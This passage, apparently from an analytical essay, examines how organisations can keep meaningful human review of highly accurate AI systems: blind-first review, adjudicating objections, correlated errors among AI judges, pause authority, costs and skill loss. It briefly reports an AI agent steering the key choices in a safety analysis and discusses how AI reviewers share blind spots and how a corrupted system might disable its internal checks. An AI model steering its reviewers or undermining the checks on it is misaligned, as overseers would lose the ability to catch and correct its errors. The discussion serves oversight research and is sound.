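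The procedure suits outputs with a short answer, such as a diagnosis or a decision on a claim. A safety analysis may take days to repeat, so the organisation could instead list the main choices in the analysis and have the reviewer record a preference on each before reading it. The agent in the Anthropic experiment had most influence over such choices, which is a reason to focus on them. The organisation could also ask the AI to present the strongest case for each option, which the researchers suggested, according to 凤凰网. This would at least give the reviewer an alternative to consider, though a reviewer who has already seen the system's choice may still be anchored to it.

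Paige Prostate, which is authorised in the United States, shows part of this procedure in use. The software looks for signs of cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies. According to its *DEVICE* record in AccessGUDID, the US government's database of medical devices, it points to a suspicious location "after initial diagnostic review" by the pathologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise describes the software as marking an area for further review if the pathologist did not identify that area at first. CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021) reports that 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images in the company's study, and that the software improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% on average.

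These official descriptions specify the order of work, but not whether the pathologist must record the first reading. An article from TinyFish says pathologists had to enter their unassisted classification in an electronic case-report form. Such forms normally belong to clinical studies, so this may describe how the company tested the product rather than a rule for hospitals. Still, the article makes the good general point that staff under pressure will soon stop making a first reading unless the workflow keeps a record of it.

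### Pressure to agree

According to Heil, Foss lists three conditions for real oversight: expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. Effective authority includes having enough time and information, and being free from pressures that make approval automatic. Reviewers in a laboratory don't face most of these pressures, and there seem to be no direct measurements of how speed targets or penalties affect people who review AI outputs.

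In the example, a reviewer spends six minutes on a case. If writing up an objection takes another 15 minutes and the manager counts completed cases, each objection takes up time in which the reviewer could have completed two and a half more. Penalties for mistaken objections would discourage reviewers even more, because nearly all objections to such an accurate system's live outputs will fail at adjudication. Reviewers who want a clean record will learn not to object.

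The volume of decisions also affects how people review them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that approving an AI agent's requests soon becomes routine. In medicine, clinicians can instead get used to dismissing alerts. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which the odds of accepting an alert were 30% lower for each additional alert during a patient's visit. At a hospital where a new records system increased interruptive drug alerts sixfold, acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4%. People under pressure seem to settle on whichever response clears the queue, whether accepting or dismissing.

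A small sample avoids some of this pressure, since reviewers in the example see only about eight cases a week. But an organisation that adds those cases to a full workload without removing other work brings the pressure back. It should set aside the 40 hours a year and leave the cases out of any productivity target. It should also not count failed objections against a reviewer unless the reviewer makes them far more often than colleagues do.

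Blind-first review also removes the pressure to go along with the AI system. Reviewers who see the system's answer first know that it is usually right and that challenging it makes work for other people. If they record their own answer first, they only have to judge the case, and the software flags any disagreement.

### Telling agreement from rubber-stamping

High approval rates are hard to interpret. The AI Architect, a newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and describes this as close to automatic. Users may have been approving automatically, but most of the requests may also have been harmless. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of the outputs.

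The first answers in a blind-first review are more informative, because even a good reviewer will sometimes disagree with the system by mistake. If a reviewer working alone is right with probability *a* and the system with probability *s*, and each case has two possible answers, then with independent errors

expected share of mismatches = a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time and a system that is right 99.95% of the time should disagree in about 5% of cases, or 20 out of 400. The chance of no disagreements in the first 100 cases is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Complete agreement over a quarter would suggest that the reviewer had seen the system's answers or was much better than expected.

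The overall agreement rate can still mislead when one answer is far more common. Suppose again that 5% of the X-rays show disease. A reviewer who enters "normal" 400 times without looking will agree with the system on about 380 of them but find none of the 20 diseased cases. An honest reviewer who is right 95% of the time will also agree on about 380, but will find about 19 of the diseased cases. The organisation should therefore calculate agreement separately for the cases the system called normal and those it called abnormal.

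Review times can support these figures. A reviewer who closes a 30-page benefit file in 20 seconds hasn't read it. Times that are the same for simple and complex cases, or that drop sharply before a deadline, also deserve a closer look. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because a file can be open while the reviewer does something else. Short times may be legitimate, as when an experienced radiologist reviews a plainly normal image. Comparing reviewers on the same cases is better than setting a minimum time, which they could wait out.

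After the reveal, changing an answer to match the system is usually correct, so a reviewer who often does so may be behaving sensibly. Seeded errors show whether the reviewer also gives way when the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer's first answer is right on 18 of 20 seeded errors, but they switch to the system's wrong answer on nine of those 18. More practice at reading cases would do little for this reviewer, who already spots most of the errors, but relying on the locked first answers would recover all nine objections.

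## What is a human objection worth when the system is usually right?

The strongest argument against keeping human reviewers is that a less accurate person who overrules a more accurate system makes the results worse. Research on people working with AI largely supports this argument.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, where g gives the gap in standard deviations). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

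In more than 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust it. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. On photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. A system that has met its accuracy threshold is presumably more like the hotel-review AI.

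AI has improved greatly since those experiments, but newer comparisons have not overturned the result. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. Other recent studies show AI improving doctors' work, but they don't settle whether people improve the results of a more accurate AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing AI advice then corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, though they sometimes abandoned correct diagnoses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that AI advice reduced treatment errors by about 13%, as judged by physicians.

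Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this view of human–AI combinations is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along. With this feedback, combinations tended to do slightly better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = 0.12). Without it, they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). But no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

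Learning may also make a review sample less useful. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had the information to do so. This makes joint decisions more accurate, but a reviewer who has learned to side with the system is no longer much of a check on it.

In all these experiments, the person's final answer is the outcome. An organisation can instead treat the reviewer's answer as evidence and let someone else decide what to do about it. Berger and colleagues note that human and AI judgements made independently and then combined statistically often beat either alone.

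### Most objections will be wrong

In the running example, the 2,000 outputs in the sample contain about one error. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of errors and wrongly object to 1% of correct outputs. In a year they will make about 0.9 correct objections and 20 mistaken ones:

share of objections that are right = 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

If every objection automatically reversed the system's output, the sample would contain about 20 wrong outputs instead of one. With these reviewers, automatic reversal would reduce errors only if the system were wrong in more than about 1.1% of cases, over 20 times its actual error rate.

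That calculation counts all errors equally. Missing a cancer does far more harm than calling a healthy patient back for another scan, so reversing the output on every objection could be worthwhile even though most objections are wrong. In the example, this would require an uncorrected error to be at least 22 times as harmful as a mistaken reversal. That is plausible when a mistaken reversal leads to a second scan, but less so when it stops somebody's benefits.

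Few of the reviewers' objections are correct because wrong outputs are rare, not because the reviewers are bad at their job. They accept 99% of correct outputs, but there are about 2,000 correct outputs for each wrong one. For half of their objections to be right, they could wrongly object to only about one correct output in 2,200.

### Sending objections to adjudication

Suppose each objection goes to a second reviewer with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer confirms 90% of the 0.9 correct objections, or 0.81, and 1% of the 20 mistaken ones, or 0.2. About 80% of the confirmed objections are then right. If the organisation reverses only the outputs that both reviewers reject, the sample has about 0.4 errors instead of one. The second reviewer reads only 21 cases a year, which takes about two hours.

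The improvement depends almost entirely on the two reviewers making different mistakes. The table varies only how often the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's mistaken objections.

| Mistaken objections that the second reviewer repeats | Confirmed objections that are right | Errors left in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 7% | 10.2 |

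Without reviewers, the sample would contain one error. Reversing an output whenever two reviewers object therefore adds more errors than it removes if the second reviewer repeats more than about 4% of the first one's mistaken objections. Two radiologists trained in the same department could easily exceed that, since both may well mistake the same harmless shadow for a tumour.

The second reviewer may also agree because they know that a colleague has objected. An organisation can prevent this by mixing disputed cases with undisputed ones and hiding both the system's answer and the first reviewer's. Mistakes that come from shared training are harder to remove. To catch these, adjudicators need evidence that the first reviewer didn't have, such as another scan, the original documents or a call to the claimant.

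Blind-first review makes this more important, because only about 1% of the roughly 100 mismatches it produces in the example are system errors. If a second independent reviewer, also wrong in 5% of cases, checked those mismatches, 15% of the remaining disputes would be system errors. A third such reviewer would raise the share to 77%. It would usually be quicker for one adjudicator to record a blind judgement, then compare both answers and the reasons for them.

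Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician, because always siding with either party would erode the independence of their judgements. An AI adjudicator could also be swayed, and they cite a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

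Adjudicators won't always reach a clear answer. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, physicians judging whether a clinician had made an error agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation should let adjudicators record a case as unresolved instead of forcing them to decide who was right.

The organisation also has to decide which answer applies until the adjudicator decides. The system is right in about 96% of the disputes in the example, so its answer should normally stand. But if the output could cause irreversible harm and has not yet taken effect, the organisation should hold it until the decision, unless the delay would be more dangerous.

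### Why a checker needs to make different mistakes

Adjudication can remove mistaken objections, but it can't recover errors that the first reviewer missed. How many of the system's errors slip through depends on whether the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses this with a formula based on a 1985 model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee:

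escape probability = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the system gets a particular case wrong, and t is the chance that the checker would miss the error. E[b] and E[t] are their averages over all cases. Cov(b, t), the covariance, is positive when the system and the checker tend to do badly on the same cases, zero when their chances of error are unrelated, and negative when the checker tends to do well on the cases where the system does badly.

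In one version of the example, 5% of the 100,000 outputs concern unusual cases, and those outputs contain half of the 50 errors. We assume for now that the checker sees every output.

| Checker | Misses among ordinary cases | Misses among unusual cases | Average miss rate over all cases | System errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5 of 50 |
| Weak where the system is weak | 8% | 48% | 10% | 14 of 50 |
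| Strong where the system is weak | 10.4% | 2% | 10% | 3 of 50 |
| Less accurate, but evenly so | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10 of 50 |

For the checker who is weak where the system is weak, the product of the averages is 0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.00005, and the covariance adds another 0.00009. The total is 0.00014, or 14 escapes in 100,000 outputs. A checker who misses 20% of errors of every kind would let fewer through, despite having twice the average miss rate. A checker's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to their usefulness.

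The formula assumes that the reviewer works without seeing the system's answer. A reviewer who has seen it may accept an error even on an easy case because of automation bias, and then more errors go undetected than the formula predicts.

Amoei and colleagues propose measuring how much clinicians' errors overlap with the model's before a hospital adopts a tool. Clinicians record unaided judgements, the model works on the same cases, and experts sort the results into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

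Testing whether clinicians and a model make errors independently takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Even if the errors were independent, the tool would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. For the far more accurate system in the running example, 2,000 cases would contain about 0.1 shared errors on average, so the audit would have to use system errors collected elsewhere.

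The overlap can also grow as the system improves. If an update removes 20 of the 25 errors in ordinary cases, the total falls from 50 to 30, but a checker who is weak on unusual cases still misses about 12 of those 30. The checker's miss rate on the system's errors rises from 28% to 41%, even though the checker is no less skilled. Amoei and colleagues call this *complementarity drift* and want hospitals to watch for it by regularly adjudicating samples from practice. For everyday oversight, though, they propose that reviewers check cases selected by warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. They see comparing the two approaches as a natural next study.

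### Whether another AI could be the checker

An AI reviewer could check all 100,000 outputs, while people check only 2,000. Even if it missed 60% of the system's errors, it would catch 20 a year, compared with 0.9 for the human sample. Judged only on errors caught, the AI reviewer could be the better choice. But if it wrongly objected to 1% of correct outputs, someone would also have to adjudicate about 1,000 mistaken objections.

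AI reviewers may also share the system's blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

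Models were sorted into five bands by accuracy, and each was compared with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

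Those models are now old, but later tests have mostly found the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was again greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

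Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges provides. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine AI judges from seven model families were tested on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

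These tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone and some answer keys are debatable. Kohli's key, for example, was the majority view of 100 people on sentences chosen partly because people disagree about them. Still, much of the correlation between the judges remained after he allowed for how much people disagreed about each item.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an exception in the two best models it tested, from the Claude and Gemini families, whose errors across 62 tasks were almost unrelated (r = 0.12). But with so few tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of models from the same two families, so the result may depend on the task or the model version.

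Combining models can also help even when their errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking the majority vote of three versions produced 131 failures on average, compared with 387 for a single version.

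Choosing models for their differences brings a smaller gain. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models whose written answers differed most in structure. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the 38 models available were so alike.

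An organisation should test a proposed AI reviewer on errors that the system has made. It shouldn't treat agreement between AI reviewers as independent confirmation, or assume that buying a reviewer from a different company makes it independent. For some kinds of error, ordinary software is a better checker. A program that recalculates a benefit payment from the written rules doesn't share a language model's error patterns, though it can check only what somebody has programmed into it.

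### People share blind spots too

Ron and colleagues used a program from a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write it independently. The programmers' versions also failed together far more often than chance would predict. In Kohli's data, ten people provided the equivalent of about four to six independent opinions, which is still better than the AI judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with an average of 0.77 between the three AI models it tested.

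For a review sample, the overlap between people's errors and the AI's matters more. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases, and every physician who answered also missed it in seven of those. Physicians missed about 43% of the diagnoses overall, so we would expect even a single physician to get four or five of the eight right. Eight cases is a small sample, and the reference diagnoses could have been wrong or the cases ambiguous. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a study of mammograms in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

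*Builder, Defender, Breaker* replies that people only need to differ from the machine they are checking, not from each other. People and language models learn in different ways from different material. For example, images altered to fool image-recognition software noticeably affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than they affect the software. A study of 2,133 diagnostic cases by Zöller and colleagues (2025), cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors did from each other.

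This is a fairly good reason to expect a person to catch some errors that an AI reviewer would miss, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular human reviewer will. Reviewers who trained on the system's past outputs or who see its answer first may come to miss the same errors it does. If the people who labeled a system's training cases later review its work, it may already share their blind spots.

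### When the dispute is about the standard

Some objections are to the rule a system applies, rather than to its accuracy. Suppose a benefits system refuses a claim because the applicant received a gift of $5,000. A reviewer might point out that the bank statement shows $500, and an adjudicator can settle that factual objection by reading the statement. Another reviewer might accept the figure but object that a one-off gift shouldn't count as income. The system's 99.95% accuracy doesn't answer that objection, because the test measured how well the system follows the rule the reviewer is disputing.

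X-rays raise the same issue. Whether an image contains a nodule is a question of fact, but how large the nodule must be before a hospital calls the patient back depends partly on how many needless scans are worth accepting to find one cancer early. Any answer key for callbacks is based on some cut-off, and a system can reproduce it perfectly even if the cut-off is a bad one.

Counting both kinds of objection together can make reviewers look much worse than they are. Suppose a rule change has made the answer key out of date for 0.5% of cases, and the system still follows the key. The sample then contains ten outputs that are correct by the key but wrong under the current rule. If reviewers object to nine of them, the organisation will record nine more mistaken objections, even though the share of objections with merit will have risen from 4% to about a third.

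Checking more outputs against the same key can't reveal this kind of problem. Ron and colleagues found that their AI-written programs shared many failures, and traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that any automatic check, however reliable, judges an output against a stated requirement and can't decide whether the requirement is right. The paper gives that decision to whoever is responsible for the requirement, and says they should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system.

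The reviewer shouldn't decide alone either. A benefits officer who ignored the gift rule in the cases they happened to review would treat those applicants differently from everyone else. If the rule's owner agrees with the objection, the organisation has to change the rule, find the earlier cases it affected, correct the answer key and test the system again. If not, the owner should give the reviewer a reason, and the organisation should record the objection without counting it as a mistake.

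The objection form should therefore have reviewers say whether they dispute the facts or the standard. They will sometimes be unsure, and some disagreements that look factual will turn out to be about the standard. For example, the physicians who agreed only weakly on whether a clinician had made an error may have seen the same things in the record but differed over what counts as an error.

This reason for keeping reviewers doesn't weaken as the system becomes more accurate, though it doesn't determine how large the sample should be. An organisation could also hear about bad rules through complaints or policy reviews, but a reviewer can see what a rule does to people who never complain.

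### What authority reviewers need

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organisation can keep human oversight in name after its reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to challenge the system. If nobody has to answer the objections reviewers file, the sample may maintain their skills but gives them no say over the system.

Reviewers need a named adjudicator, a deadline and a written answer for their objections, so that getting a decision doesn't depend on the goodwill of the team running the system. The adjudicator should be able to reverse the output, order a search for similar cases and pass disputes about the standard to whoever is responsible for it. Reviewers also learn from the written answer whether they were right, which they seldom find out any other way in live cases.

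Somebody also has to be able to pause the system. Amoei and colleagues would have the organisation name in advance the people who can do this, and require them to order a new audit after a major update or a sign of danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising the halt and timing it. It adds that the halt has to work from outside the system, because whatever corrupted the system may also have disabled its internal checks.

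A single objection shouldn't pause the whole system. In the example, that rule would stop the system about 21 times a year, nearly always without cause. A reviewer could instead be allowed to hold one output, and a named manager could pause one type of output after a confirmed serious error. Two confirmed errors in a quarter could trigger a wider pause, which would rarely be a false alarm.

Pausing is only realistic if the organisation has something to fall back on, such as an earlier version of the system or people who can do the work. The system in the example issues about 1,900 outputs a week, which would take a specialist roughly 190 hours to review. The five reviewers could just about manage that by working full-time on nothing else. An organisation that can't cover even a week without its system will be under great pressure to dismiss any objection that might require a pause.

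Reviewers also need protection from reprisal, because a manager who saw only that 96% of a reviewer's objections had failed might think the reviewer was incompetent or obstructive. Someone other than the manager responsible for the system's savings targets should decide reviewers' pay and promotion. Nobody seems to have measured whether such protections make reviewers more willing to object.

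## What does the sample cost against the savings from automation?

Reviewing every output in the running example would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million a year. The 2% sample takes 200 hours and costs $20,000, so the organisation keeps 98% of what it saved by ending full review. But the $20,000 covers only the reading. Somebody also has to run the scheme, settle disputes, and find and train the reviewers.

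### Costs beyond reading time

Suppose that these overheads come to $150,000 a year. The amounts below are assumptions, chosen to show where the money might go.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Reading 2,000 outputs | $20,000 |
| A part-time manager for the scheme | $80,000 |
| Recruiting and training reviewers | $25,000 |
| Preparing 100 planted errors, at two hours each | $20,000 |
| Software and record-keeping | $17,000 |
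| Adjudicating about 100 mismatches, at half an hour each | $5,000 |
| Testing each reviewer on 60 unaided cases | $3,000 |
| Total | $170,000 |

The organisation still keeps 83% of the saving from automation, but each review now costs $85 instead of $10, and it expects to spend $170,000 to find one real error.

Most of the scheme's overheads don't depend on how many outputs people read. Doubling the sample to 4% would add about $25,000 for reading and adjudication, or $12.50 for each of the 2,000 extra reviews. An organisation that has already paid for the scheme should therefore consider whether 2% is too little. For a small organisation that issues 5,000 outputs a year, full review costs only $50,000, a third of the scheme's overheads, so it would do better to keep checking everything.

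It could also pool its reviewers with others. Twenty organisations of that size, sharing the example scheme, would pay $8,500 each. Each would supply only 100 outputs a year, too few to keep even one reviewer's skills up, but together they would supply 2,000. Pooling works best when the members use the same system under the same rules, because they can then combine their results. If they use different systems, each has only its own 100 reviews to learn from, and the reviewers have to master 20 sets of local rules.

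The cost depends mostly on what the reviewers do with the rest of their time. Forty hours of review a year is about 2% of a full-time job. Radiologists who spend their other hours on scans that the system can't read are already on the payroll, and much of that work keeps them in practice. Benefits officers who hear appeals are in a similar position. But if the system has taken over everything these specialists know how to do, the organisation has to pay them to stay. Five full-time specialists each working 1,800 hours a year would cost $900,000. With overheads, that is more than the organisation used to spend on full review, so it might as well have them review nearly everything.

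Random sampling sometimes reduces total human work. In Deng's simulations of fraud screening, the system may handle transactions alone only once random audits have supplied enough evidence that it is safe. On one dataset, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10%, and 37.6% when it was 30%. On two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything because the evidence never became strong enough. The system in the example has already passed, so it would benefit mainly if it had to qualify again after each major update.

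### The sample as insurance

Since the sample finds so few errors, most of its financial value has to come from limiting a rare, serious failure that the accuracy metrics do not show. It pays for itself when

yearly cost < p × L × d

where p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, and d is the share of that loss that qualified people would avert. If p is 1% and d is 10%, p × d is 0.001. The sample then breaks even at a loss of $20 million if it costs $20,000, and at $170 million if it costs $170,000.

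| Chance of failure (p) | Share averted (d) | Break-even loss, reading only | Break-even loss, with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | $200 million | $1.7 billion |
| 1% | 2% | $100 million | $850 million |
| 1% | 10% | $20 million | $170 million |
| 1% | 75% | $2.7 million | $23 million |
| 5% | 75% | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |

The range is very wide, and nobody knows p or d well enough to choose a row. An organisation that has run its system for ten years without a serious failure can be 95% confident only that p is below about 26%. To show with the same confidence that p is below 1%, it would need about 300 failure-free years of its own, or one failure-free year from each of about 300 similar systems. Lists of publicly reported incidents are little help because they leave out the systems that ran without trouble.

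The value of d depends on the kind of failure. Suppose an update raises the error rate tenfold, the automated monitors miss it, and the fault would run for a year without human review. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see and the organisation acts once they have caught two, it would act after about 2.7 months on average and could avert roughly three-quarters of the loss. But if the failure is a single disastrous output, such as one wrong safety calculation for a bridge, the sample has a 2% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to read it before anyone acted on it. A random sample therefore protects fairly well against recurring errors but very poorly against a single catastrophe. Organisations that fear such a catastrophe should have people check every output of the most dangerous kind.

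L is often easier to estimate than p or d, so an organisation can also work backwards from it. If the possible loss is $50 million and the sample costs $170,000 a year, p × d must exceed 0.34% for the sample to save more than it costs. The sample would break even, for example, at a 3.4% yearly chance of failure if people would avert a tenth of the loss, or at about 0.7% if they would avert half. Managers may find it easier to judge whether those figures are plausible than to invent a probability.

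An organisation might sensibly pay more than the break-even amount for the sample if the loss would bankrupt it, which is why people buy fire insurance. But it will tend to pay too little when other people bear the loss. For example, a benefits agency that wrongly refuses thousands of claims may eventually pay them, but it usually won't compensate a family that lost its home in the meantime.

### Rebuilding lost expertise

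If an organisation ends human review and later needs it again, it may find that nobody can still do the work. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software to track the depreciation of fixed assets. The firm learned that they had lost the skill only when a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software provider to correct the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work. The software followed fixed rules and was much less capable than current AI.

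Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, estimates that producing one senior expert costs about €433,000, including four years of study, the salary forgone during them, and 20 years of learning in the expert's own time. Workers bear 93% of this and employers about €32,000. Replacing the example's five reviewers would cost about €2.2 million in all, which is small beside the break-even losses above. Time is the bigger obstacle, because rebuilding takes eight to nine years in Catrinescu's model. Workers also paid their share because they expected a career in return. If a system does nearly all the work, recruits have less reason to train at their own expense, and the employer might have to pay much more than before.

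Economists have begun to model why a firm might let this happen. In the model that Catrinescu extends, by Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, a worker's skill S changes according to

dS/dt = κ × [(1 − u) × S_max − S]

where u is the share of the work done with AI, S_max is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. Skill eventually settles at (1 − u) × S_max, so someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill. At κ = 0.3, a person who gives up AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. At κ = 0.1, which Caosun and Aral use for expertise that takes about a decade to build, it takes nearly seven.

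In the model, a manager can foresee the loss of skill and still rationally accept it, because the extra output comes before the loss. With illustrative values, a manager who looks three years ahead sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The manager's choice leaves the worker with 75% of their potential skill, compared with 86% under the worker's own choice.

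Under the equation, a reviewer whose only unaided work is 2% of their former caseload would fall to about 24% of their potential skill after five years at κ = 0.3, and eventually to 2%. But Caosun and Aral assumed this straight-line relationship between practice and skill and did not measure it. In Tatel's comparison, occasional practice prevented most of the decline in accuracy, which suggests that a little practice preserves more than a proportional share of skill. If so, the equation underestimates how much skill small samples preserve, though nobody knows by how much.

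Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, reach a similar result by another route. In their model, a worker is less productive than the AI and useful only when it fails. The share of the work that must pass through the worker to keep their skill constant is

γ / (φ × π + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the speed of forgetting and φ is the speed of learning. With the values they use in several illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 63% when the AI fails 35% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, workers need more involvement to stay skilled, while the firm has less reason to provide it. Workers in this model learn from the AI's failures, however. Blind-first review gives them unaided practice whether or not the system fails, so the formula probably overstates how much of it they need.

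Singh and colleagues also consider workers who can change employers. In one numerical example, a firm that builds skill earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that builds none but gains the skill of workers who move to it earns 7.732. A hospital that pays to keep up its radiologists' skills could lose them to one that does not. But workers in the model also value jobs that build skill, so a firm that can't offer higher pay may attract better people by offering such jobs.

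Models differ on whether lost skill comes back. Caosun and Aral assume that practice restores it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a critical threshold past which the loss reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show how a society could lose its shared knowledge if accurate AI advice leaves people too little reason to learn. In their model, more accurate advice can eventually make people worse off. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that more AI assistance can lower productivity if it affects how people develop skill, or if the AI is unreliable.

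These papers explain how sensible decisions could add up to a bad result, but they do not establish that this is happening, and none of them estimates what a retained review sample is worth. That value depends partly on whether lost skill can be recovered, which is disputed. An organisation can take more risks with skill that returns within two or three years of renewed practice than with skill that is lost permanently.

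### The case for ending review

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that AI should read chest X-rays on its own. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha compared an X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist checks. Jha regards a chest X-ray as one more data point. For X-rays taken with portable machines, he would have the AI report only whether the tubes and lines are in place, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether a lung has collapsed.

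Jha's argument depends on the premise, reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis. That may be true in intensive care, where staff X-ray the same patient repeatedly to follow a known illness, but it is less convincing when a family doctor orders an X-ray for a persistent cough. Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter, replied that autonomous AI would need highly reliable, continuous detection of drift, which did not yet exist. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

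The comparison with blood counts is a good argument against re-reading every X-ray, but a weaker one against keeping a review sample. Laboratories regularly check their counters with control samples of known value. A manufacturer can supply those, but the equivalent check for X-rays depends on radiologists who can still read one unaided. Jha expects radiologists to stay but do different work, including quality control, and a retained review sample could be part of that.

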